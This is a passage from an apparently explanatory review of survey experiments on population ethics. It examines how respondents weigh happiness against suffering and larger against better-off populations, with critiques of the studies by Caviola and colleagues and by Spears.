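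A *p*-value of .22 means that if happiness and misery counted equally, a gap at least as large as the one in Study 2a would still appear in about 22% of samples. It does not show that they do count equally. The 95% interval for Study 2a, which gives the range of gaps compatible with the data, runs from misery counting about 0.1 points more to happiness counting about 0.4 points more. So if misery does count more, as the team had expected, the difference is probably small. In the full world of Study 2b, though, misery could have counted for up to 0.4 points more, about half the size of the effects themselves.

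Researchers who want to show that two things are equal usually decide beforehand how small a difference would be negligible, then check that the whole interval falls below it. The team did not do this, and chose both sample sizes by rough estimate. These were also the only two of the nine experiments that it did not preregister, meaning it did not publish its hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The lack of preregistration is less worrying because the team predicted the opposite result and had no obvious motive to steer the analysis towards symmetry.

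A more serious problem is where to measure from. The team measured both ratings from 4, but the newcomer at 0 already scored more than that. If people like having an extra person for some reason unrelated to her happiness, this liking raises the rating of the happy newcomer and the miserable one alike, and so makes happiness look more important and misery less important than they really are. The comparison changes if we measure from the neutral newcomer's score instead:

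| World before the addition | Happy, from 4 | Miserable, from 4 | Happy, from neutral newcomer | Miserable, from neutral newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million people at 0 | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Nobody | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.39 | 1.87 |
| Ten billion people at 0 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

On this measure, misery counted for about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as happiness in every world, which would be a weak asymmetry.

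Caviola and colleagues considered this problem and repeated the analysis with each person's rating of the neutral newcomer as a control. The results barely changed. But a control of this kind normally adjusts for differences between respondents in how much they like extra people, without subtracting their average liking. The article reports no test that subtracts it, and chance may explain some of the gaps in the table. Subtracting it would also be a mistake if people like an extra person at 0 but see nothing to like in an extra person at -100.

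Much therefore depends on whether people really value a neutral newcomer, and why. The second evaluator is fairly confident that they do, and would like researchers to repeat Study 2a around the world and compare the answers with living conditions in each country. The result is less secure than the evaluator's confidence suggests, because the preference almost disappeared in the full world of Study 2b, where the neutral newcomer scored 4.04. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either study, and Reinstein looked for follow-up work and found none.

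Even symmetrical ratings would not show that bliss and torment cancel out. A respondent who answers 6 for the happy newcomer and 2 for the miserable one may mean that the first is a big change compared with other improvements and the second a big change compared with other setbacks. She might still refuse to accept one in exchange for the other. A direct test would add both people to the same world and ask whether it had become better or worse.

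## How many happy people outweigh the unhappy ones?

In their first three experiments (Studies 1a to 1c), Caviola and colleagues described worlds containing both happy and unhappy people and asked what share must be happy for such a world to be better than no world at all. Someone who gives equal amounts of happiness and suffering equal weight should answer just over half. The average answer was higher in all three experiments, although people in Studies 2a and 2b rated adding one happy person to a world about as good as adding one miserable person was bad. Caviola and colleagues never tested adding a happy and a miserable person to the same world.

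### Love and torture

Study 1a had 474 respondents, in two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some of these people were always extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the others were always extremely unhappy, with experiences like being tortured. They wrote down what percentage would have to be happy, and what percentage unhappy, for the world to be "overall positive rather than negative". On average, they said 75.6% would have to be happy.

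The average answer of 75.6% corresponds to about three happy people for each unhappy one (75.6 / 24.4 ≈ 3.1). But the ratio rises steeply as the happy share approaches 100%. Someone who answers 90% wants nine happy people for each unhappy one, and someone who answers 99% wants 99. If half of a sample answered 51% and the other half 99%, the mean would be 75%, or 3 to 1, although nobody in the sample would want a ratio close to that.

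The other group imagined 1,000 people who each spend the same proportion of their time extremely happy and the rest extremely unhappy. They wanted happiness to fill 75.0% of the time, almost exactly the same as the first group's answer. Everyone fares alike in this second world, so the first group was probably not just objecting to the unfairness of some people being in love while others suffer torture. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may replace the hard question about a population with an easier one about how good the same mixture would be within a single life.

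Women wanted a higher share of happiness than men (78% against 72%), and liberals wanted a higher share than conservatives. People less willing to relive the worst day of their lives in exchange for reliving the best also wanted a higher share, though this correlation was very weak. How happy respondents felt, at that moment or in general, made no difference.

One objection is that torture is more intense than falling in love. If so, someone who weighs equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally would still want far more than half of the population to be happy. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to address it in the next two experiments.

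### Mild and extreme lives

In Study 1b they used the scale from -100 to +100 that they later used for the newcomers, and described +1 and -1 as only slightly better or worse than feeling nothing either way. They divided 356 respondents into four groups, which read about different combinations of mild and extreme lives. The last column of the table shows a totalist's answer if "mild" means +1 or -1, as the scale suggests.

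| Happy people | Unhappy people | Mean share that must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person | Totalist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72.0% | 2.6 | just over 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82.0% | 4.5 | just over 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 61.9% | 1.6 | about 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 64.6% | 1.8 | just over 50% |

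People wanted a larger share of happy people when the suffering was extreme and when the happiness was mild. Caviola and colleagues had also predicted that people would want a larger share when both were extreme than when both were mild, because they expected the badness of suffering to grow faster with intensity than the goodness of happiness. The means fit this prediction (72.0% against 64.6%). The difference was significant in a simple test (*p* = .004) but fell just short of significance in a test that allowed for the number of comparisons (*p* = .06).

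However, the answers changed far less with intensity than the scale implies. When the happy people were at +100 and the unhappy ones at -1, respondents wanted about 160 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. When the happy people were at +1 and the unhappy ones at -100, they let one unit of happiness make up for about 22 units of suffering. No fixed weight on suffering can produce both answers. It seems more likely that people started from the idea that most of the population should be happy and then adjusted a little for intensity.

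David Althaus, one of the researchers, similarly observes in a comment on *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* that on these figures a world counts as good overall when 18% of its people endure the worst suffering imaginable and the rest are barely happy. Respondents may not have taken the numbers literally. In the extracts that Reinstein posted, the second evaluator complains that Study 1b did not establish whether people accepted the scale.

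### Equal intensities

For Study 1c, Caviola and colleagues made all the experiences mild and told respondents that the good and bad ones were exactly equally intense. Respondents were also asked to assume that everyone in the imagined world would consider an hour of the good experiences followed by an hour of the bad ones neutral overall, and worthwhile if the good part lasted very slightly longer. The team excluded four people who rejected these assumptions and one other person, leaving 278 respondents.

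The mean answer fell to 61.8% for a population, or 1.6 to 1, and 60.4% for a lifetime, or 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of respondents answered either 50% or 51%, as someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would. For the overall mean to be about 61%, the other 63% of respondents must have averaged about 67%, or 2 to 1. The 1.6 to 1 ratio therefore doesn't describe the typical respondent in either group.

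In the Study 1b group that read about mild happiness and mild suffering, only 19.6% answered 50% or 51%. That share nearly doubled when the researchers stated that the intensities were equal, which suggests that many people had imagined the suffering as more intense. Caviola and colleagues conclude that this partly explains the lopsided ratios, but that people also give suffering more weight than equally intense happiness.

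If they are right, many respondents overruled the people they were judging. Someone in this world who is happy 55% of the time would consider her life good, but a respondent who requires 60% would not. Caviola and colleagues point out that this is not a contradiction, because a moral view can differ from what the people concerned want. Still, it is surprising that so many people would hold this view, which is a reason to look for other explanations of their answers.

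### Pushing a button

All of these questions were about which worlds are good, but in a pilot study with 172 people, the team asked about an action. Respondents imagined a button that would create a new world containing 10 people who generally suffer and some number of people who are generally happy. They said how many happy people there would have to be before they would push the button. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each suffering person.

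That figure comes from the article's supplementary materials, and some later accounts describe it imprecisely. Magnus Vinding, who also wrote the critique of MacAskill, reports in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* that people "on average" required about 100 to 1. A median of 1,000 means that half of the sample would have accepted 1,000 or fewer. The mean could be very different, since a single answer of one billion would have raised the mean of 172 answers above five million.

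The answer format may also have inflated the ratio. In Studies 1a to 1c people answered in percentages, so they would have had to write 99% to express 100 to 1, which looks extreme. When people can type any number, 1,000 looks like an ordinary round figure. Althaus mentions another pilot in which a "multiplier" wording produced a median ratio of 8.5, compared with 3 to 4 for the usual wording. He thinks the change should make no philosophical difference, but says it affected the ratios considerably more than changing the intensity of the happiness and suffering did.

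The psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman had asked a similar question two decades earlier in a pilot study of only 14 people, which Caviola and colleagues describe. Pressing a button would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version it would also give someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure, and in the other it would give ten people a minute of pleasure each. Nobody was willing to press it. When Rozin and Royzman asked how much pleasure would be enough, the lowest answer in the first version was 800 minutes. In the second version, all but one person said no number of people would be enough.

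But that button hurts someone who already exists. Most people think it is wrong to hurt one person so that others can enjoy themselves, whatever they believe about the relative weight of pain and pleasure. The button in the pilot by Caviola and colleagues creates the people who suffer, and the typical respondent was willing to push it if it also created enough happy people. Rozin and Royzman's result is therefore a precedent for the pilot's method more than for its ratio.

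Althaus also describes a pilot with 101 people about creating just one person, this time with a magical machine. On a scale from 1 ("extremely bad") to 7 ("extremely good"), people rated creating a happy person at 4.4 and creating an unhappy person at 1.4. These ratings are 0.4 points above the midpoint and 2.6 points below it. Althaus attributes this difference to the machine, the button or both, though the pilot alone would suggest that the public accepts something close to the asymmetry.

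The pattern may arise partly because people judge those who cause harm especially harshly. If that were the whole explanation, the pattern should have reversed when the researchers asked about *preventing* a person from being created, because the act that looks harmful is then preventing the happy life. But preventing an unhappy person scored 5.5, 1.5 points above the midpoint, while preventing a happy person scored 3.1, 0.9 points below it. Unhappiness still seemed to count for more, though with so few respondents the gap could be due to chance. The 3.1 also fits poorly with neutrality, which implies that preventing a happy life isn't bad.

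### Why single additions looked symmetrical

Suppose someone agreed with the average answers in both sets of studies. She starts with an empty world and adds one person at +100 and one at -100. If the first addition is exactly as good as the second is bad, she might conclude that the world is neither better nor worse than an empty one. By the same reasoning, after 500 such steps, a world of 1,000 people, half in bliss and half in torment, would still be no worse than an empty one. But the average respondent in Study 1b wanted about 720 of those 1,000 people to be blissful.

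The two averages come from separate studies, so nobody has shown that individual respondents are inconsistent in this way. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. Equal ratings need not mean that bliss and torment cancel out, and misery counted for about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as happiness when measured from the neutral newcomer's score. That is fairly close to the 1.6 to 1 ratio in Study 1c, though well below the 2.6 to 1 ratio for extreme lives in Study 1b.

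Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a whole population differently from a change to it. A respondent who pictures a world with hundreds of people in agony may find it hard to call that world good. A respondent who is asked about adding one person may simply judge a blissful life good and a miserable one bad. This is plausible, but it mostly describes where the difference appears, not why suffering should weigh more in the whole than in the change. The machine pilot also produced very lopsided ratings for a single addition.

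The distinction between value judgments and action judgments can help explain that pilot's result and the jump to 100 to 1. People may think a world would be good overall and still be reluctant to create it, because they would feel responsible for everyone in it who suffers. But the distinction cannot explain why the results of Studies 1a to 1c differ from those of Studies 2a and 2b, since participants in all five studies made value judgments.

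Bruers thinks that the lopsided ratios may come from the wording. Caviola and colleagues asked what share of happy people would make a world "overall positive", and he proposes also asking what share would make it "overall negative". Imagine two respondents who both give the average answer from Study 1c, that 62% must be happy:

- Ana gives suffering about 1.6 times as much weight as happiness. For her, a world stops being good as soon as fewer than 62% are happy, so she would call it negative once more than 38% are unhappy.
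- Ben weighs the two equally, but he doesn't call a world positive or negative unless one side clearly outnumbers the other. He would call it negative only when 62% are unhappy.

Ana and Ben would give the same answer to the original question but different answers to the reversed one. If most people are like Ben, Studies 1a to 1c contain no real asymmetry and the conflict with the single additions disappears. The original wording allows for this possibility. It defines "positive" as better for the world to exist than not, which suggests a single dividing line, but participants were never asked for the *minimum* share of happy people. Someone who thinks 51% is technically enough but wants a clearer margin might well write 60%.

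Bruers's explanation fits Study 1c best, where the average was only about 12 points above half. It is harder to believe that Ben would need a margin of 25 points, as in Study 1a, although the greater intensity of torture could explain some of that. Nobody appears to have asked the reversed question yet.

### What MacAskill and his critics conclude

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill cites the symmetrical ratings when he argues that it is good to create happy people. He asks why creating a flourishing life should not be good if creating a life of suffering is bad. It was reasonable for him to rely on Studies 2a and 2b, because they tested whether a happy life is worth adding at all.

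The ratios also support his position more than his critics acknowledge. Under the strict asymmetry, a world with even one miserable person is worse than no world, however many happy people it contains. Participants rejected that view if they answered less than 100% in Studies 1a to 1c or named a number of happy people for which they would push the button. Even those who required 100 happy people for each unhappy one gave happy lives some weight.

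Vinding accepts that MacAskill summarises one question accurately, but objects that MacAskill leaves out the findings that point the other way. The omission matters because any large future will contain both happy and miserable lives. Vinding is most concerned about a future in which a small minority, which could still be trillions of beings, suffers extremely. To evaluate such a future, we need to know whether the happy lives outweigh the miserable ones, and knowing that people welcome the addition of a happy person when nobody suffers does not help much. This is a strong reason to treat the ratios as the more relevant evidence, even if the exact numbers are unreliable.

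But he puts too much weight on the button pilot. He suggests that people may ignore side effects more fully when they imagine a new, self-contained world, so the 100 to 1 ratio might be closer to their real view. But the worlds in Studies 1a to 1c and the empty world in Study 2b were also self-contained, and the ratings in Study 2b were symmetrical. In his essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, he adds that people might apply a similarly strong asymmetry to settling other planets, and that representative governments would then prioritize preventing the worst futures over creating the best ones. A question about ten unhappy people is much weaker evidence for this than the direct studies of space settlement he calls for.

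Vinding also cites a survey by Brian Tomasik, in which about 45% of 99 respondents said that no number of extra happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering. Yet the average respondent in Study 1a was willing to call a life good overall when a quarter of it felt like torture. Different people answered the two surveys, but a stable view about the weight of suffering seems unlikely to produce both results. People may refuse even a minute of agony when they imagine going through it themselves, but tolerate far more when it is presented as a percentage of someone else's life.

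Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, uses the ratios to judge the actual world. He starts from the Gallup World Poll, in which people in more than 150 countries rate their own lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, like the one Spears used. Between 2005 and 2011 the average was 5.3, slightly above the middle. He treats everything below 5 as suffering and multiplies it by a weight, from 1.5 at step 4 to 3 at step 0. Suffering then makes up 58.6% of the total and happiness 41.4%.

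His best argument is about the burden of proof. Researchers who report an ordinary average already assume that a step below the middle counts exactly as much as a step above it, and they rarely defend this assumption. If most people give suffering more weight, we should at least ask whether averages should also weight it more.

But his conclusion depends heavily on the weights. On his figures, happiness exceeds suffering by about 1.5 to 1 before any weighting, so suffering predominates only if it counts for more than about 1.5 times as much as happiness. That is almost exactly the ratio from Study 1c, the only one of the three studies that specified equal intensities. With a weight of 1.6, suffering would make up only about 51% of the total. The 37% of respondents who weighed the two equally would still find more happiness than suffering.

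The choice of a neutral point matters even more. MacAskill argues that life becomes worth living well below the middle of the ladder, perhaps at step 1 or 2. If the neutral point is step 4, suffering would have to count about five times as much as happiness to outweigh it. Contestabile replies that people may prefer a life to nonexistence even when it contains more suffering than happiness, so the point where the two balance can be higher than the point where life becomes worth living. He also cites a pilot in which 128 people placed the point between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.3 on average. With that neutral point, almost no surplus of happiness would remain, even if happiness and suffering counted equally. However, Contestabile takes his weights from Caviola and colleagues, who asked when it would be better for a world to exist than not. He therefore applies weights from a question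 about existence around a neutral point that is meant to mark where happiness and suffering balance.

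## More people or better-off people: Spears's policy choices

Caviola and colleagues' respondents rated newcomers without having to take anything from the people already there. Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people?*, came closer to testing a trade-off between adding people and benefiting them. In his first three studies, people chose between a smaller population with a higher average income and a larger population with a lower one. In another study, they ranked six populations that differed in size and quality of life.

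### A larger population at a lower average income

Spears experimentally varied the size of the populations and found that, on average, people were more likely to choose an option when its population was larger. Many respondents said that a larger population of people living good lives could be better if average well-being fell little or not at all. Their answers also depended on the numbers and on the kind of question, so the studies don't establish a single rate at which people would trade average income for extra people.

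Varying the population size can show whether it affects people's choices. In an invented example, Smallland has 10 million people with an average income of $30,000, and Largeland has an average income of $28,000. Half of the respondents read that Largeland has 10.5 million people, and the other half read that it has 15 million. Total income is $300 billion in Smallland, and either $294 billion or $420 billion in Largeland. Someone who cares only about average income would choose Smallland in both versions, while someone who cares only about total income would choose Smallland in the first and Largeland in the second. If Largeland is clearly more popular in the second version, size must have mattered to some respondents, because nothing else differs between the two groups.

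This comparison is more informative than the overall share who choose Largeland, because people who pick at random choose it equally often in both groups and so don't affect the difference. But it shows only the net effect of Largeland's size. If support rises from 30% to 40%, perhaps a tenth of people responded to the size, or perhaps a fifth moved towards Largeland and a tenth, who prefer smaller countries, moved away.

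As in the survey about the couple, respondents may also have been thinking of benefits to others, since a larger country has more workers to support its pensioners.

Caviola and colleagues also point out that Spears asked about income rather than happiness, so it is unclear how happy his respondents imagined people on different incomes to be. This affects which option a totalist should choose. Suppose that each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, and that life on $1,000 a year is neutral. Then the average person in Largeland is only about 2% worse off than the average person in Smallland, although her income is about 7% lower, and total welfare is higher in Largeland even when it has only 10.5 million people. But a totalist who believed that people on the lower income were miserable would choose the smaller population however large the other one was. So we can't infer that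 a respondent who chose the smaller, richer population cares about averages.

### Fewer long lives or more short ones

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 British people that used length of life instead of income. Respondents chose between possible future worlds, and 69% preferred a world of 2 million people who live for 100 years to one of 64 million who live for 75. The larger population would have 24 times as many years of life in total (4.8 billion against 200 million).

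This result is compatible with Spears's finding that size makes an option more popular. Many of his respondents accepted a larger population when the average fell slightly or not at all, but losing a quarter of one's life is a large loss. The British respondents may have given the extra people some weight, but not enough to make up for the loss of 25 years each.

The preference for fewer, longer lives also weakened as lives got longer. The researchers report that it began to flip at 150 years, and only 52% preferred 2 million people who live for 200 years to the alternative with more people. With 198 respondents, that is too close to an even split to show which world most people prefer. People may want everyone to have a full life before they care about numbers. Or they may have compared each world with their own. A life of 75 years is slightly shorter than British people can now expect,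 so it may have looked like a loss, whereas 150 years would be a large gain.

### Who pays for the larger population?

Spears's income choices resemble the choice between options H and C in the worked example, where ten people at +50 either rise to +55 or are joined by two others at +50. But the worked example specifies that the same ten people exist in both options. If a survey gives only the size and the average of each population, respondents have to guess who the people are. Twelve people with an average of +50 could be any of the following:

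| The larger population | Who is worse off than in the smaller population (ten people at +55)? |
|---|---|
| Twelve entirely different people at +50 | Nobody |
| The same ten people at +50 and two newcomers at +50 | The ten |
| The same ten people at +55 and two newcomers at +25 | Nobody |

Averagism favours the smaller population in all three cases because its average is higher, at +55. Totalism favours the larger one because its total is 600 rather than 550. Anyone who thinks the larger population is better in any of these cases therefore rejects averagism.

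Neutrality is harder to test. In the second row, each of the ten people is 5 points worse off in the larger population, and the newcomers' lives count for nothing on the strict view, so a believer in neutrality has to prefer the smaller population. In the third row, nobody is worse off and the newcomers still count for nothing, so she has no reason to prefer either. In the first row, nobody exists in both populations, so the person-affecting view that leads to neutrality gives her no basis for calling either better. In the first and third rows, she shouldn't call the larger population better, but she can choose it without contradicting herself if the survey requires a choice.

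Preferring the larger population is therefore clear evidence against strict neutrality only in the second row. Spears partly avoids this problem by varying population size, because people who choose arbitrarily should not become more likely to choose a population when it grows. But people who care about size when comparing two separate populations may still refuse to make existing people poorer for the sake of new ones.

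Some philosophers also claim that size doesn't matter when comparing separate populations. *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* describes a thought experiment in which Narveson compared a small, hardy population struggling against the elements with a much larger one in thriving cities. He considered the two worlds equally desirable as long as their people were similarly happy. A respondent who accepts a lower average to have more people presumably disagrees with him, even if she imagines two entirely different groups.

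Caviola and colleagues describe the income studies as simple comparisons of populations, with no mention of people who exist in both and are poorer in the larger one. On that description, respondents weighed the number of people against how well off they are on average, but not the interests of existing people against those of possible people. The same is true of the ranking study.

Real policies rarely fit one row of the table. The Economist points out that a policy often changes how many people exist and who they are, so an analyst can't simply compare the same people with and without it. If a government pays parents to have more children, today's adults exist either way and may pay higher taxes. A century later, almost everyone alive will have been born after the decision, and many would not have existed without it. Respondents may therefore imagine the second row if they think about the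 next ten years, and something closer to the first if they think about the next hundred.

*The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* argues that neutrality also has different implications for families and for governments. On the interpretation the paper prefers, neutrality gives a couple no reason against having a child. But in policy choices that affect who will exist, it can provide reasons against creating people, and common sense then needs other moral reasons to outweigh them. So we shouldn't expect believers in neutrality to be indifferent to every population policy. Some might oppose a larger population, and others might support it for reasons other than the welfare of the people it adds.

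A better test would tell one group of respondents that everyone alive today exists in both outcomes, and that the larger population is possible only if these people pay a tax. Another group would read about the same incomes and population sizes, but with different people in each outcome. Much lower support for the larger population in the first group would suggest that people prioritize those who already exist. The survey should also vary whether existing people lose something they have or only miss out on a gain, as the ten people do in option C. Caviola and colleagues cite extensive research finding that bad events, such as losing money, affect people more than good ones, such as gaining it. A strong reaction to the tax might therefore reflect a dislike of losses more than a priority for existing people.

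### Six populations to rank

In the ranking study, each of the six populations had either "10 billion" or "many more" people, who led bad, good or excellent lives. Respondents could rank populations as equally good. The table compares their answers with three views and applies the strict asymmetry to whole populations.

| Quality of the lives | Totalism | Averagism | Strict asymmetry | Share who agreed with totalism |
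|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | larger is better | equally good | equally good | 46% |
| Good | larger is better | equally good | equally good | 35% |
| Bad | smaller is better | equally good | smaller is better | 69% |

At most 35% of respondents could have followed totalism at all three levels. Another 12% were indifferent to population size when the quality of life was the same, as averagism requires. More than half therefore fitted neither theory.

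The share of people who accept neutrality may be larger than 12%, because the 12% includes only those who were indifferent to size at every level. Someone who holds the strict asymmetry prefers fewer bad lives, so she would not be counted. The 54% who did not rank the larger excellent population higher include this 12%. The percentages are consistent with all of the other 42% holding the strict asymmetry, but also with all of them preferring a smaller population whatever its people's lives were like.

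At least 11% of respondents favoured having more people if their lives would be excellent, but not if they would be merely good. These respondents may have thought that an extra life improves the world only if its quality is above some threshold, which philosophers call a critical level. Or they may have thought that a larger population has some drawback, which excellent lives would outweigh but merely good lives would not.

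The answers about bad lives are also puzzling, because 31% of respondents did not prefer the smaller population. Only 12% were indifferent to size in every case, so the other 19% either preferred *more* bad lives or were indifferent in only some cases. Some may have answered carelessly. Others may have thought that a bad life can still be better than no life, in which case even a totalist could want more such lives. When Spears asked about a couple and their third child, he avoided this ambiguity by describing the miserable life as not worth living.

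Caviola and colleagues object that Spears did not say how many people "many more" meant or how much better an excellent life was than a good one. This matters when both size and quality differ. Suppose an excellent life is worth +80 and a good life +40. A totalist prefers 10 billion excellent lives to 15 billion good ones, but prefers 25 billion good lives to the 10 billion excellent ones. An averagist prefers the excellent lives both times, so the two agree if the totalist imagines 15 billion people. The objection is weaker for the results in the table, because any increase in the number of good lives is an improvement for a totalist. However, the study did not directly measure the strength of people's preferences, so some of the 46% may have seen only a trivial advantage in more excellent lives.

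### The worry about overpopulation

Some of Spears's respondents mentioned overpopulation in their comments, and Caviola and colleagues think this concern probably distorted the results. The smaller populations already had 10 billion people, more than are alive today, and "many more" might have made respondents think of hunger, pollution and crowded cities.

If people lead excellent lives, crowding has not ruined those lives. But respondents may not have believed the description, or may have thought that a larger population would destroy wildlife or leave less for later generations. Those reasonable concerns have little bearing on whether the extra lives are good in themselves.

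Worries about overpopulation could produce an apparent asymmetry between happiness and misery. Suppose 23% of respondents always ranked the smaller population higher because they feared crowding, and 46% followed totalism for both excellent and bad lives. Then 46% would prefer more excellent lives and 69% would prefer fewer bad ones, as Spears found, although nobody in either group gave misery extra weight.

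A commenter on *the psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the later experiments by Caviola and colleagues, says it is "incredibly hard" to get people to consider only the person created, and not that person's parents or society. The side effects of having one happy child may be mostly good, but the side effects that come to mind with billions of extra people are probably mostly bad. That may be one reason why only 46% ranked the larger excellent population higher, while almost 80% of respondents in the survey about the couple counted a happy life as a reason to have the child.

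Fear of crowding probably can't explain every preference for fewer people, though. In the British survey, the larger world had only 64 million people, slightly fewer than now live in the United Kingdom, and most respondents still chose the world with 2 million. People in the smaller world lived 25 years longer, which was a good reason to choose it, but space was hardly a problem in either world. Spears's 46% therefore probably underestimates how many people would value extra excellent lives if they could ignore the side effects, but his study can't show by how much. Caviola and colleagues later tried to rule out crowding when they asked about much larger populations.

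## Huge happy populations and additions that lower the average

In Studies 3a to 3c, Caviola and colleagues tried to stop respondents worrying about overpopulation. They described pairs of imaginary civilisations, each with several Earth-like planets, and told respondents that neither would have problems with overpopulation, environmental damage or a lack of resources. They excluded anyone who did not accept this. Only one civilisation in each pair could come into existence, so nobody who already existed would gain or lose.

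### Ten times as many people

In Study 3a, 789 respondents compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size, with one always ten times as large as the other. About half of the respondents read that everyone in both civilisations was happy, and the rest read that everyone was unhappy. Both groups then repeated the comparisons for people whose lives were exactly neutral. In the table, 1 means a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, 4 no preference, and 7 a strong preference for the larger one.

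| Lives | 1,000 against 10,000 | 1 million against 10 million | 1 billion against 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

An averagist would answer 4 every time. A totalist would always prefer the larger happy civilisation, and would have more at stake as the numbers grew, because the difference rises from 9,000 people to 9 billion. Respondents instead favoured the larger happy civilisation when the numbers were in the thousands, but slightly favoured the smaller one when they were in the billions. Answers varied widely, and at least a sixth of respondents must still have preferred ten billion happy people to one billion. The preference for fewer unhappy people grew as the numbers rose. The team calls this pattern "asymmetric scope sensitivity", where scope means the number of people affected.

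In his essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding concludes that people care more about preventing huge miserable populations than about creating huge happy ones. He expects this asymmetry to persist, and perhaps grow, when populations reach the trillions, but notes that nobody has tested this. He compares the pattern to the philosophical view that each extra happy life adds less value than the one before, while extra misery never becomes less bad. Thomas Hurka has defended the part about happy lives. Parfit considered it but eventually rejected it.

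However, diminishing value cannot explain the rating of 3.71. Even if the ten-billionth happy life adds almost nothing, ten billion happy people are no worse than one billion. Someone who prefers the smaller civilisation must see some drawback in size itself, and the neutral comparisons suggest that many people did. Between the thousands and the billions, ratings fell by 1.17 points for neutral lives and by 1.41 for happy ones, so most of the fall occurred even when no happiness was at stake. If people's dislike of large populations grows with size, it would also strengthen their preference for the smaller unhappy civilisation, and could widen the gap by itself.

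We can try to remove this dislike by subtracting the ratings of neutral civilisations. Happy civilisations then score 0.47, 0.35 and 0.23 points higher than neutral ones as the populations grow, and unhappy civilisations score 1.61, 1.42 and 1.16 points lower. On this measure, unhappiness lowers ratings at least three times as much as happiness raises them at every size, but the aversion to extra unhappy people shrinks as populations grow.

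This correction is rough. The article combines neutral ratings from two groups, one that had just been thinking about bliss and one about misery. Liking for larger neutral populations also correlated strongly with liking for larger happy ones (0.70) but only weakly with answers about unhappy ones (0.29), so subtracting all of it may overcorrect the unhappy comparisons. The team controlled for the neutral ratings in its own analysis and found that unhappiness still had a stronger effect overall. It did not test whether the gap still widened with population size, the trend that Vinding extends to trillions.

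Respondents also wrote down an ideal population size. For the happy civilisation, the article gives the median as 1.5 million in its results and 1 million in its discussion. Both numbers are tiny compared with today's population, but respondents could assume that other humans lived elsewhere. They had also just seen sizes from 1,000 to 10 billion, and some may have picked a number near the middle of that range, which is about 3 million counting in tenfold steps.

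For the unhappy civilisation, the median answer was 100, although 0 would have prevented all the suffering. Caviola and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that some people may want humanity to continue for its own sake. Or respondents may have thought that a civilisation has to contain somebody.

### The same total with a different average

In Study 3b, 825 respondents chose between civilisations with equal total happiness. One group chose between 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40, both of which total 240,000. On average, they clearly preferred the 4,000 happier people (2.35, where 1 is the strongest preference for them and 4 is no preference). A separate group chose between 4,000 people at -60 and 6,000 at -40, and preferred the 6,000 about as strongly. The results hardly changed when the team replaced thousands with millions or billions.

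A dislike of large populations cannot explain this, because the group that read about unhappy people chose the larger civilisation, even when it had six billion people instead of four. But the answers don't show that these respondents are averagists. The totals are equal, so a totalist has no reason to prefer either civilisation and might use the average to break the tie. Someone who cares most about the worst off would also choose +60 over +40 and -40 over -60. An experiment can measure how much total welfare people would give up for a better average only if the totals differ.

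### How many people make up for a lower average?

Study 3c asked 461 respondents to compare civilisations that differed in size and average happiness. Some compared 1,000 people at +100, a total of 100,000, with a larger civilisation whose people were less happy. Others compared 1,000 people at -100 with a larger civilisation whose people were less unhappy. The researchers told half of each group to answer quickly and the other half to reflect. In the table, 1 means choosing the civilisation with the better average, 4 means "equally good", and 7 means choosing the one with the better total.

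| Larger civilisation | Its total (plus or minus) | Happy, quick | Happy, reflective | Unhappy, quick | Unhappy, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at ±90 | 9 million | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 at ±70 | 7 million | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 at ±50 | 5 million | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million at ±50 | 50 million | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion at ±50 | 50 billion | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

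With quick and reflective answers combined, respondents preferred a civilisation of 100,000 people at happiness level +90 to one of 1,000 at +100. When the 100,000 were at +70, respondents were about indifferent on average, though individual answers were spread widely on both sides of the midpoint. At that point, 70 times as much total happiness roughly made up for a drop of 30 points per person. When the larger civilisation was at +50, respondents preferred the smaller one, even when the larger had a billion people and 500,000 times as much total happiness.

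Caviola and colleagues suggest that people require a minimum average happiness, somewhere above +50, and that no number of extra people can make up for falling below it. They infer that people would also reject Parfit's repugnant conclusion, although they did not test lives at +1. They also mention a simpler possible explanation, which is that happiness per person stops at 100, so people can easily see that 90 is very good, but a total of 50 billion is hard to judge.

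The scale may have caused some of the reluctance about +50. Of the 622 people recruited, 159 answered incorrectly when asked how someone at level 0 would feel, and 96 of them thought such a person would be extremely unhappy. If 0 meant extreme unhappiness, +50 would be halfway between misery and bliss, and the billion people there would have roughly neutral lives. The team excluded everyone who failed the question, and the results followed the same pattern when it put them back. But if a quarter of recruits misread the scale, some of those who passed may also have pictured +50 as a mediocre life.

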